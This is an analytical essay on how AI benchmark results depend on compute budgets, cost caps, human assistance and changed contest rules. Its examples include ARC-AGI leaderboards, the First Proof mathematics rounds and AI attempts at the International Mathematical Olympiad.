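The official limit also applied only to submissions. The score of 213 points still depended on generating thousands of programs per problem, which no student could do in the ten hours allowed. The exact number is unclear, because *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives it as 10,000 per problem in one place and 10,000 per subtask in another. Since each problem has several subtasks, the second figure would mean several times as much computing.

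Better models soon made the extra submissions unnecessary. OpenAI later tested a version of its next model, o3, on the same problems. For each problem, it generated 1,024 candidates and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing. With this much simpler selection rule, it scored 395.64 within the 50-submission limit. By March 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reported a gold-level 439.28 on the 2025 problems with at most 2,000 generated programs, and 507.66 with up to 5,000. That system receives the official verdicts on its earlier submissions before trying again, so its attempts aren't independent. It also allows up to 50 rounds per subtask, whereas the olympiad allows up to 50 submissions per problem.

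*RefineRL* (2026) uses a clearer label, "Score@50", for its results on the 2024 problems. The label includes the submission limit, so a reader who sees it next to "Score@10,000" is unlikely to compare the two scores directly. It still doesn't show how many candidates the system generated before choosing what to submit.

### o3 and score-against-cost curves

ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark from ARC Prize, consists of grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private tasks, using six samples per task at a cost of $26 per task. With 1,024 samples per task, it scored 87.5% on the same tasks at $4,560 per task.

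The second run cost about 170 times as much and solved about 12 more tasks, at roughly $38,000 per additional task. ARC Prize ranked only the cheaper run on its public leaderboard, which had a $10,000 limit, and reported the other separately. From then on, it also required every result to include its cost, because a score alone could no longer show whether a system was better or more money had been spent on running it.

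ARC Prize argued that the older GPT-4 could not have reached these scores with any amount of computing. But OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks. It later released a different version under the same name, so customers could never reproduce either result exactly.

A *score-against-cost curve* plots each system's score against its cost, usually on a scale where each step multiplies the cost by ten. A line connects results for the same model at different effort levels. The table compares o3's two runs with figures that ARC Prize published for Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026.

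| Model | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview | 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview | 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Medium effort | 91.5% | $0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | High effort | 92.0% | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Max effort | 92.5% | $2.33 |

In 18 months, the cost of scoring about 88% fell by a factor of nearly 7,000. Running Opus 4.8 at maximum effort costs two and a half times as much as at medium effort and raises the score by one point, so the extra spending isn't worthwhile for most purposes.

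A system is on the *Pareto frontier* of such a plot if no other system scores at least as well for less money. Both o3 runs are now far from the frontier. Buyers can ignore systems off the frontier and choose among the rest based on how much an extra success is worth to them.

A curve fitted across different systems can be a poor guide to how much any one of them would improve with more spending. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) fitted a line to ten systems and found that each tenfold increase in cost was associated with a gain of about 15 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1. Between its two runs, o3 gained only about five points per tenfold increase. The more expensive systems were often better designed too, so the 15 points don't reflect spending alone.

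Cost becomes more informative when scores approach the maximum. *Tycho* (2026) describes a harness that played the public ARC-AGI-3 games with GPT-6.2 Sol for an average of $35 per run, about 1% of the cost of an earlier run with Claude Opus 5. Both the model and the harness changed, so the saving can't be attributed to either alone. The harness's developers argue that systems now differ in the cost of a run and the number of actions, not in whether they complete the games.

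### ARC Prize's $10,000 cap

ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run on the semi-private tasks. According to TBPN Digest's *arc prize launches arc agi v3 a game based agentic benchmark* (2026), the cap is meant to stop AI companies from overwhelming the benchmark with computing power. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the four models on its first leaderboard had cost between $2,200 and $8,900 each to test, according to a repost on the site Elektrine. To limit costs, ARC Prize also stopped a model once it had taken five times the human median number of actions on a level.

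In June, testing Claude Opus 4.8 on the 55 semi-private games cost more than the $10,000 cap. ARC Prize published the score anyway and announced that it would set a hard maximum per game in future. In September, all 12 of its GPT-6 Astra runs exceeded the cap, costing between $17,332 and $49,791. After Astra's release, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still stated that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000. ARC Prize also kept the cap in its testing policy when it updated the policy to mention Astra.

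ARC Prize seems to have made an exception for Astra, or stopped applying the cap to ARC-AGI-3, without changing the published rule. The results could still be consistent with the rule if the cap covers only what ARC Prize itself spends. It calculates costs at retail prices but accepts free credits from AI companies, so it may have paid less than $10,000. But ARC Prize doesn't give this explanation, and a cap on its own bill wouldn't keep a rich company from using more computing than its rivals.

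The difference could have affected the scores. A budget of $10,000 spread evenly over 55 games is about $182 per game, while Astra's runs averaged between $315 and $905. A hard stop at $182 would have cut off many games. It might also have lowered the scores of the low-effort runs most, because in the standard harness Astra cost almost twice as much with no reasoning effort as with the maximum. A model that reasons less on each move may need many more moves.

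ARC Prize handled this better in 2024, when it published o3's $456,000 result but kept it out of the ranking. It could similarly have labelled Astra's scores as above the cap, so that readers knew Astra had not been run under the same limit as the models tested in March.

### Dollars, tokens or hours

A dollar limit suits a buyer, but the amount of work it covers changes whenever prices do. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the firm's index, which combines several benchmarks, at about 15% of the cost per task. A system that exceeded a $10,000 cap in September might therefore have a successor two months later that performs equally well and stays far below the cap.

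Repricing can change whether an old run qualifies under a leaderboard's cost limit. Willison noted in December 2024 that o3's cheaper run on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks had cost $6,677. ARC Prize now lists the same run, which used 111 million tokens, at $66,772. That implies about $600 per million tokens, apparently the price of OpenAI's o1-pro, which ARC Prize used as a stand-in for a time. ARC Prize's page also says it has since switched to $80 per million, which would make the cost $8,880. The run behind the 75.7% score used 33.5 million tokens, which cost $2,680 at the $80 price but would have cost about $20,000 at the $600 price, twice the leaderboard's limit.

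The bill also depends on *caching*, where the provider charges less for text it has recently processed. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) found that a run cost about five times what its researchers had projected, because less of the input came from the cache. The price per token also doesn't indicate the price per task. TNW reported that GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as Sol's, but that a task cost only 75% more at maximum effort.

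Token counts don't change when prices do, but different companies' models divide text into tokens differently, and a large model uses more computing per token than a small one. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 204 reasoning tokens per answer and Google's Gemini 4 Neon used 9,852. Kelly and colleagues warn against comparing such counts across companies. A shared limit of 5,000 tokens would have barely affected Astra but severely restricted Neon, which scored only one point lower on a single try.

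A token limit can also make a model fail a question it would otherwise have answered well. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on the multiple-choice benchmark GPQA-Diamond, and that some companies hosting the model cut it off earlier. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Haiku 5.5 ran out of tokens in only 2.0% of its runs, but those runs affected 14.7% of the question groups.

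Clock time matters when someone is waiting for the answer, but it is a poor measure of how much computing a model does on a company's servers. Busy servers can slow a run, and the company can speed it up by spreading the work over more machines. The larger o3 run used 170 times as many tokens as the smaller one but took only about 11 times as long per task, 13.8 minutes compared with 1.3. Technical timeouts can also impose an unplanned time limit. ARC Prize had no score for Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort on ARC-AGI-2, its second set of grid puzzles, because requests to the model kept timing out.

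A time limit works much better when everyone uses the same hardware. In ARC Prize's annual competition, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), entries run offline on one graphics processor for nine hours, so the time limit also limits the computing. Price changes don't affect this limit, and anyone with the same processor can repeat the run. But the rule excludes the largest commercial models. For an earlier ARC-AGI-3 contest, ARC Prize let entries that called commercial models spend up to $1,000 and run for up to eight hours, while entries that needed their own computing got eight hours on a specified graphics processor.

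For most tests of commercial models, a dollar limit is best if the claim is about value for money, and a generous token limit is better if researchers want to repeat the test on the same model later. Either way, evaluators should publish the counts of uncached input, cached input and output tokens, the elapsed time and the date of the prices, so that anyone can recalculate the cost when prices change. The rules should also state how a task that reaches the limit is scored or whether it is excluded. ARC Prize marks missing answers as incorrect on its leaderboard, but it left out Opus 4.8's incomplete run, and those two choices can give the same model very different scores.

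## Human help and the meaning of "autonomous"

Limits on tokens and money don't cover the time of human experts, which can replace some of the computing. In February 2026, two researchers used Gemini 3 Deep Think, a public Google model, on a research problem that asked for an efficient algorithm. They sampled several outputs and combined the best parts. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that their algorithm was as efficient as the one Aletheia, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical research, had found without human help, and that they used much less computing.

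Most people would call Aletheia's result autonomous and the other one assisted, even though people take part in every test. Someone has to choose the problem, start the system and judge the answer, so evaluators who claim autonomy have to specify which kinds of help they exclude.

### Forms of human help

The table lists the main forms of help, with a suggested rule for each.

| Form of help | Example | Rule for an "autonomous" result |
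|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Mathematicians pick ten problems for a test | Allow, if the evaluators choose before the run |
| Rewording the problem | Someone translates an olympiad problem into a formal language | Allow, if every system gets the same published text |
| Hinting | "Try induction on the dimension" | Exclude |
| Sending a draft back | "Step 3 needs more detail" | Exclude |
| Choosing among outputs | An expert submits the best of five proofs | Exclude |
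| Repairing | A mathematician fills a gap in the proof | Exclude |
| Formatting | Someone adds a missing bracket so that the file opens | Allow, if recorded |
| Restarting or extending a run | Someone starts again after a server error | Allow, if recorded and the same for every system |

Even a fairly worded problem can give away part of the answer. One problem in a June 2026 test asked for a proof that a certain limit is √3, so the systems had the right value from the start. Another asked whether a certain kind of mathematical structure exists. It does, but one of the four systems tried to prove that it doesn't.

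A request for more detail contains no mathematics, and Feng and colleagues thought that a result might still count as autonomous after such a request if the full transcript showed that people had supplied no ideas. But they also pointed out that only an expert can tell which step of a research-level proof is weak, so asking for more detail on a particular step may draw on expert judgment.

An expert can help a system a great deal without suggesting any step of a proof. Suppose each draft has an independent 20% chance of being correct. If an expert rejects every wrong draft and asks for another, up to five in all, the chance of ending with a correct proof rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The chance is the same if the system writes five proofs at once and the expert picks a correct one. In both cases the expert does the checking, so evaluators can publish the 67% as long as they describe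 it as the result of a system working with an expert.

Software may do the same jobs if it is part of the system. Aletheia has separate components for writing, checking and revising solutions. People designed the checking component, but before they saw the problems.

For help during or after a run, a useful test is whether someone who knows no mathematics could have given it. Such a person could restart a crashed program or add a missing bracket, but couldn't find the gap in a proof. Extra time passes this test and can still change the score, so it needs a record. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, provide a good example. They ran their own harness, Ansatz, on ten research problems, and it solved eight within its time limit. They lifted the limit for the other two and made the system stop to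 reconsider its approach before it resumed one of them, which it then solved. Because they recorded this as an operator intervention, readers can separate the eight solutions from the ninth. (A language model, not a mathematician, accepted all nine.)

### First Proof in February: a definition without checks

First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, tested AI on research problems three times in 2026 and changed its rules each time. The problems come from the work of mathematicians who have solved them but not published the solutions, so no system can have seen the answers in training or find them online.

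*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions with proofs of roughly five pages or less. The organisers published the questions on February 5 and the solutions on February 13. In between, anyone could try any system, with full use of the internet. The organisers asked participants to share complete transcripts if possible. They had no formal marking scheme and said that the set was not yet a benchmark.

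Feng and colleagues quote the definition of success on the project's website. The AI had to produce a proof "in an autonomous way" and to the usual standards of the mathematical literature, without relying on people for "any mathematical idea or content" or for help in isolating the core of the problem. This definition rules out hints and repairs but doesn't mention people choosing among the AI's outputs. Feng and colleagues concluded that the rules seemed to permit this, although they thought it could give a huge advantage unrelated to the AI's capability.

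Nobody checked whether participants had followed the definition. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an unreleased model on all ten problems with "limited human supervision". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After experts commented on some proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts.

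The model was also still in training. It solved two problems over the first weekend and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training continued, so the five solutions came from successive versions of the model rather than one fixed system. OpenAI at first thought a sixth solution was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It disclosed all this and wrote that its process was "not as clean as we would like" for a controlled evaluation. Its account shows that a model in training, with some expert help, could produce about five proofs that were probably correct, but not how many it would have produced alone.

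Google DeepMind's team interpreted the same rules much more strictly. It pasted the problems into Aletheia unchanged and passed the outputs through a checking prompt written in advance. Nobody asked the system to explain anything, even when the reviewers didn't understand a step. Aletheia solved six of the ten problems, according to a majority of the experts the team consulted, although two of the seven experts on one problem considered the proof incomplete.

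People did make one choice. The team ran two versions of Aletheia, based on different Gemini models, and selected a preferred solution for each problem. One version had four correct solutions and the other had five. On three problems only one version was right, so choosing at random would have given 4.5 correct solutions on average. The team's selections gave six, and its expertise accounts for the difference of 1.5. Feng and colleagues disclose the selection and publish each version's results, so readers can make this calculation.

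OpenAI's five and Aletheia's six don't show which model was better, because the two companies allowed different kinds of help and each arranged its own expert reviews. The organisers had also tried many of the questions on public models, with one attempt each, and found that the best systems struggled with many of them. They expected that rerunning the questions or conversing with the models would improve the answers, but chose to do neither.

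### June: the organisers run the systems

For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves, under conditions set out in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Each system had to consist of code that called publicly available models. It received ten problems at once and had 24 hours to solve them with no further human input. The organisers did not limit tokens but required each system to record how many it used. They published the code, logs, solutions and referees' reports.

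Each entry ran on a fresh rented server that First Proof controlled, so the entrants could not give hints, return drafts or pick the best of several runs. The organisers described the autonomy of these systems as "near-guaranteed", compared with "not verified" in February. They no longer had to trust a developer to say that its system had produced a proof alone.

Thirty mathematicians marked the solutions, with two or three marking each one. Random animal names replaced the systems' names, which made it harder for a referee to favour a particular company. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Fixing a gap in a proof counted as a minor revision if the referees judged that a mathematician in the field could do it so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction.

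| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Between them, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems, but no single system solved more than six. The total of seven was counted after experts had separated the correct proofs from the incorrect ones. A mathematician who ran all four systems would get 39 documents, most of them wrong, and would have to find the correct ones.

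Because the number of problems was fixed, readers could also calculate a success rate for every system, which they could not do with February's voluntary submissions. Three systems used the same main model, so readers could see how much the extra software helped. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as a single prompt to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil, which can also consult Google's and Anthropic's models, cost 27 times as much as the single prompt and passed one more problem. Each system ran only once, so chance could account for the one-problem difference.

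The test had no token cap, so cost was one of the results rather than a fixed condition. That design suits a comparison of what different approaches can achieve in a day, but it doesn't show how the systems would rank if each had $100 to spend.

The organisers still had to make some decisions during the test. They helped fix minor errors in the typesetting code, which is harmless. They were less consistent about technical failures. On problem 6, server errors at OpenAI lasted longer than ProofCouncil's time limit for a reply, and the organisers recorded no solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the same problem, which passed, came from a separate retry.

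A retry after a server error gives the system no mathematical help, so both allowing and refusing one are compatible with autonomy, but the choice affected the comparison. Without the retry, ChatGPT would have passed four problems to ProofCouncil's six, a gap of two instead of one. If both had received a retry, the gap might well have been two again, at five to seven, since the organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved the problem. Momus also had timeouts or a timing fault in its own software, which its developers said had corrupted the run. The one-shot rule therefore tests the reliability of a harness as well as its mathematics, and the rules should state in advance which technical failures allow a second run.

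### October: a penalty for wrong proofs

In June, a system lost nothing by submitting a bad proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, for example, "solved" one problem by citing a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper it cited contains no such theorem. Finding such errors takes experts a long time. In Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the organisers, called the marking "kind of a painful, thankless task".

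First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores in October to encourage systems to submit nothing rather than a wrong answer. Referees now gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and crediting earlier work. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a missing solution scored 0, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct.

In the simplest case, a correct proof always scores 1 and a wrong one −1. A system with a chance *p* of being right then expects *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points from submitting. To do well, it has to estimate *p* and submit only if its estimate is above one half.

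The organisers kept the 24-hour limit, public models and single attempt, but raised the maximum length of the human proofs from eight pages to 12. They tested five systems. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models each one used, and Jiang and colleagues give the number of correct solutions and the search settings.

| System | Main models | Web search | Submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
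| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | On | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | On | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | On | 10 | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | Apparently off | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | Apparently off | 10 | 0 |

ProofCouncil's nine solutions cost $1,888 in all, and GPT-6 Astra's seven cost $36, a difference of $926 for each additional correct solution. That may be cheap for a mathematician with one important problem, but the single prompt is the better buy for someone who wants to try a hundred ideas. Astra solved the only problem that ProofCouncil missed, so every problem had at least one correct solution.

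Siege was the only system that declined to answer any problems, and it declined five. Under the simplified scoring above, its three correct and two incorrect solutions would earn 3 − 2 = 1 point, while MerLean's four correct and six incorrect ones would earn 4 − 6 = −2. (The real totals differ because each score is an average of several referees' marks.) But First Proof's announcement led with the number of correct solutions, which treats a missing proof the same as a wrong one and puts MerLean ahead of Siege. Readers can see which system wastes less of a mathematician's time only if they also look at the scores under the new rule.

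October's separate scores for crediting earlier work also distinguished correct proofs from properly cited ones, which June's pass mark had not clearly done. In June, the organisers told referees not to place a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however bad its citations. Several proofs that passed had borrowed from a published paper without acknowledging it. In October, seven of GPT-6 Astra's proofs were correct, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil raised the number with adequate citations to seven. February's definition required the literature's usual standards of scholarship as well as rigour, so some of the correct proofs would not have counted under it.

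First Proof announced that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more problems than in June. OpenAI's model went from five to seven, but ProofCouncil went from six to nine, which is three more, unless First Proof now counts the problem that ProofCouncil lost to server errors. A rule about retries would have prevented this confusion. The problems were new each time, so the rounds can't be pooled into one record or treated as a precise measure of progress.

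### Unequal access to the web

A search can't find First Proof's solutions, but it can find related work, which often matters as much. In June, three of the four systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof of a similar theorem. On another problem, none of the four identified an existing conjecture as relevant, although a published result on it would have settled part of the question.

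GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean therefore had an advantage in October that Siege and Humanize apparently lacked. Astra also ran at maximum reasoning effort, while Claude Opus 5.5, the model in Siege, ran only at high effort. Siege's three correct solutions don't show that Opus 5.5 is worse at mathematics than Astra, because the systems also differed in their harness, their search setting and how readily they submitted answers.

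Humanize scored zero with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. First Proof concluded from this that open-weight models are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months that Epoch AI had measured on general benchmarks. The lack of web access probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since referees found major errors in all of Humanize's submissions. Jiang and colleagues' harness, running GPT-6 Astra without web access, also recorded solutions to nine of the October problems, although no expert has marked them. But one open-weight model in one harness is weak evidence about open-weight models in general. First Proof could test the effect of search directly by running each system with and without it.

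### The objection to public models only

The public-models rule excluded some of the strongest systems. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the rule kept Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos out of the June round. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs his own informal tests, said he would have liked to see the companies' internal models tested, "just to see where the actual frontier currently is".

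His objection is correct about what the test measures. The June results cover four systems that the public could use at the end of May, so they can't support a claim that AI in general was unable to solve problem 4. Eight days before the October results came out, OpenAI showed how much a test of public systems can miss when it announced, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a large set of results on open problems from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had attempted.

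The organisers chose the rule for two reasons. Williams told Scientific American that a public service for mathematicians needs to test models they can use. Abouzaid and colleagues also wanted "total clarity about prompts and human interaction", and concluded that they had to run all the tests themselves and publish the record. OpenAI's October release lacked that clarity, because it included the prompts for only ten of its 372 results. Even a correct, computer-checked proof doesn't show whether a mathematician steered the model towards it.

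Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that Terence Tao made a similar complaint in a 2026 lecture, where he listed undisclosed human guidance among the gaps in the evidence about AI and mathematics. Their benchmark takes the same approach as First Proof but uses problems that nobody had solved. Each system works alone in a published harness, with a budget of $300 for each of 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. OpenAI's internal model solved a higher share of its 4,000 problems, but the problems and conditions were different, so the gap doesn't measure how far ahead the internal model is.

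The public-only rule is the right one for First Proof's main table, because mathematicians can repeat an entry or buy the same help only if the model is public. The organisers could add a second table for unreleased models, using the same problems, deadline and referees. They would have to label its results as less certain, because a company that won't release its model may also refuse to publish the logs or let outsiders run the model.

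### Autonomy levels and interaction cards

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a standard way to describe human involvement in any mathematical result, including results outside a controlled test. It classifies each result on two scales. The first describes who did the work, as "primarily human", "human-AI collaboration" or "essentially autonomous". The second rates the mathematics, from level 0 for negligible novelty to level 4 for a landmark breakthrough.

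Rating autonomy and significance on separate scales prevents a high rating on one from being mistaken for a high rating on the other. Aletheia solved several Erdős problems that had been listed as open for decades, essentially on its own, but most turned out to be elementary. The researchers placed three of these solutions at level 0 and one at level 1. They placed an autonomous calculation in arithmetic geometry at level 2, publishable research. None of their results reached level 3 or 4. "Essentially autonomous" refers to the mathematical ideas, not the writing. People wrote the final version of every paper because the researchers believe that only humans can take responsibility for its contents.

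They also propose a *human-AI interaction card*, a short list of what people gave the system and what it returned, with a link to the full record. The card for Aletheia's February entry to First Proof has four steps: a person pasted in the problem, Aletheia responded, a person supplied the checking prompt, and Gemini 3 Deep Think responded.

The card is accurate but omits the team's choice between two solutions, which helped raise the total to six. A better card would have a line for each form of help, even if nobody gave it. The table does this for three First Proof entries.

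| Form of help | OpenAI's internal model, February | Aletheia, February | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | Staff sometimes suggested earlier strategies | None | None |
| Drafts sent back | Staff asked for clarification on some proofs | None | None |
| Choice among outputs | Staff chose the best of a few attempts on some problems | Staff chose between two solutions | None |
| Checking and formatting | Staff passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT | A fixed prompt, with no editing by people | Organisers fixed minor typesetting errors where needed |
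| Restarts | Staff tried again as training continued | None reported | One retry, on problem 6 |

ChatGPT's entry counts as essentially autonomous. The two versions of Aletheia, which produced four and five correct solutions, also do when taken separately, but their combined total of six depended partly on human judgement. OpenAI's entry is harder to classify because the company said that humans helped with "some" attempts, but its announcement did not identify which. Some of its five solutions may have been fully autonomous, but until readers know which ones, "human-AI collaboration" is the safer label for the set.

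The novelty scale doesn't suit First Proof well, since the organisers already have a proof of every statement. Autonomy levels are also hard to compare across publications, because researchers define them differently. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) includes regular human review and course correction in its highest level of autonomy, but work done that way would not count as autonomous in First Proof. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a system reaches level 4 if it works independently towards goals set by people, and level 5 only if it also chooses the goals. ChatGPT's June entry would reach level 4 at most. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses levels 0 to 4, which depend partly on who verifies the work. The same entry might reach only level 2 on that scale, because human referees decided whether the proofs were correct.

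A single level can also hide differences within one project. *ZGCM-1* describes an AI model's development, in which AI did operational work, such as running experiments, at level 4 but designed the architecture at level 3 at most. The paper therefore recommends rating each task separately. Separate ratings would also suit a set of ten proofs, since a person may have given a decisive hint on one and no help with the other nine.

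## Comparisons with people: changed contest rules and human baselines

First Proof's organisers wrote their rules with AI systems in mind. Most of the contests behind headlines about AI "beating humans" were designed for people, and their rules don't cover things that no person could do. For example, the regulations of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) cover matters such as invitations and appeals against sanctions. Because the contestants are people, the regulations don't need to limit how many copies of a contestant may work on one problem.

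Some rules severely restrict students but barely affect machines. A time limit restricts a student much more than a company that can add machines, and a ban on books matters less to a model trained on much of the world's published mathematics. Other conditions put machines at a disadvantage. A student gets most of the marks for a proof with a small gap, while a system that must write its proof in a formal language gets nothing until a computer accepts every step.

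Anyone who says that AI beat people at a contest has to name each change to the contest, whether it favours the AI or the people. The olympiad is a useful example because AI companies attempted it in three successive years, each time under different conditions.

### The 2024 olympiad: translated problems and extra days

In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six olympiad problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and then translate the proofs back (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

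Translating an olympiad problem into a formal language such as Lean can give away a number that students have to find. DeepMind said that its systems had found such answers themselves. Companies that use different translations are in effect taking different exams. The mathematician Joseph Myers wrote Lean versions of olympiad problems that everyone could have used. In an online discussion during the 2025 contest, the researcher Jason Rute (2025) doubted that a company then preparing an announcement would use them.

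The extra time mattered more. According to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days over the others. At least one of the four solutions therefore came long after the students' time limit. Each solution was worth seven points, so complete solutions within the limit could have earned at most 21 points, below that year's silver cutoff of 22. Under the students' time limit, the same systems on the same machines would probably have earned a bronze medal at best.

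### The 2025 olympiad: two scores of 35

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported scoring 35 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Both systems read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit, which removed the two largest differences from the human exam. Preparation and the choice of graders still differed between the systems and the students, and between the two companies.

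Marking at the olympiad is an elaborate process called coordination. vEnhance, who wrote *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), was a coordinator at both contests. Each problem's coordinators first solve it themselves, then write a marking scheme that assigns points to partial progress. After the exam, they read the students' scripts and meet each country's leader to agree on the marks. The 2025 scheme for problem 3 was so harsh that vEnhance several times had to call over the problem's senior coordinator to confirm it to a leader.

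The marking schemes are confidential, so a company can't apply them itself. In an online discussion on June 28, 2025, about two and a half weeks before the exam, the mathematicians Myers and Buzzard (2025) considered how to mark AI solutions. Myers assumed that a proper comparison with students required the same schemes. He wrote that the companies should already have asked the organisers to let coordinators mark AI solutions after finishing the students' scripts.

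Google DeepMind says it arranged for IMO coordinators to mark Gemini's solutions by the same criteria as the students', and that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35. OpenAI instead had three former medallists mark each proof independently.

The choice of marker rarely matters for a complete and clearly written proof, because any competent mathematician will give it full marks. It could have mattered in 2025 because both companies scored exactly 35, the minimum for gold, so one lost point on any of the five solved problems would have meant silver. OpenAI published its proofs, and in the discussion under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, readers who had gone through several of them found the style odd but the arguments complete. OpenAI's 35 is therefore probably right, although nobody checked it against the official marking scheme.

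Some of the olympiad's own markers disputed claims that AI solutions had been officially graded. In *IMO 2025*, one of them called such claims "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of individual graders is very different from using channels that the contest's officials have endorsed. The coordinator in *A brief perspective* reported that company representatives had walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to judge solutions on the spot, and that no formal agreement or regulation governed AI participation.

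These complaints are hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's account unless they concern other companies, and neither coordinator names the company whose staff brought the laptops. Dolinar's statement is good evidence that Gemini's proofs deserved 35 points, but weaker evidence that the marking followed every step of the procedure for students, such as the meeting with a team leader.

Even perfect marking assesses only the finished proofs, so a proof secretly written by a mathematician would have received the same seven points. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, the IMO's review did not cover the system, the processes or the underlying model. Dolinar told Scientific American that the organisation could not validate the amount of computing, any human involvement or "whether the results can be reproduced". The IMO thus vouched for the tasks and the marks, while readers had to rely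 on each company for the identity of the system and the conditions under which it ran.

### Hints, training and the difficulty of the exam

Google DeepMind prepared this version of Gemini for the contest by training it further on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, giving it access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and adding general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. Students prepare in much the same way, often for years, but they can't bring a collection of solutions into the exam hall.

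The hints may have made no difference to the score. DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said that a Deep Think system without the olympiad material or special instructions also scored 35 points, The Decoder reported. Aidan McLaughlin, a researcher at OpenAI, said that his company had used no olympiad-specific context either. The IMO confirmed only the solutions that Google DeepMind submitted, so the only source for the other Deep Think score is Ramasesh himself.

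General advice also differs from a hint about a particular problem. In a separate experiment with the public model Gemini 2.5 Pro, researchers added "Let's proceed by induction" to the first problem and told the model to use analytic geometry on the second. A coach who hasn't seen the paper can still tell every student to try small cases first, but recommending induction for problem 1 requires having thought about that problem. As a simpler test, one reader of *A brief perspective* would call it cheating if the prompt for problem 4 contained the number 6 anywhere.

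Gemini Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before giving a final answer. The students' rules forbid conferring but give no way to decide whether this is one contestant thinking or several conferring. Rules for machines could avoid the question by limiting the total amount of computation.

The medal also depended on an unusual set of problems. vEnhance considered problems 1 to 5 surprisingly accessible and problem 6 brutal. Forty-five students tied on 35 points. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* pointed out that models available before the contest had done fairly well on the same problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one medium-difficulty problem when it could submit the best of four attempts. The score needed for a medal rises when students do well, which corrects for an easy exam, and gold required six more points in 2025 than in 2024. But this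 correction reflects what students find easy, and a problem that is routine for most olympiad students may be hard for a model, or the reverse.

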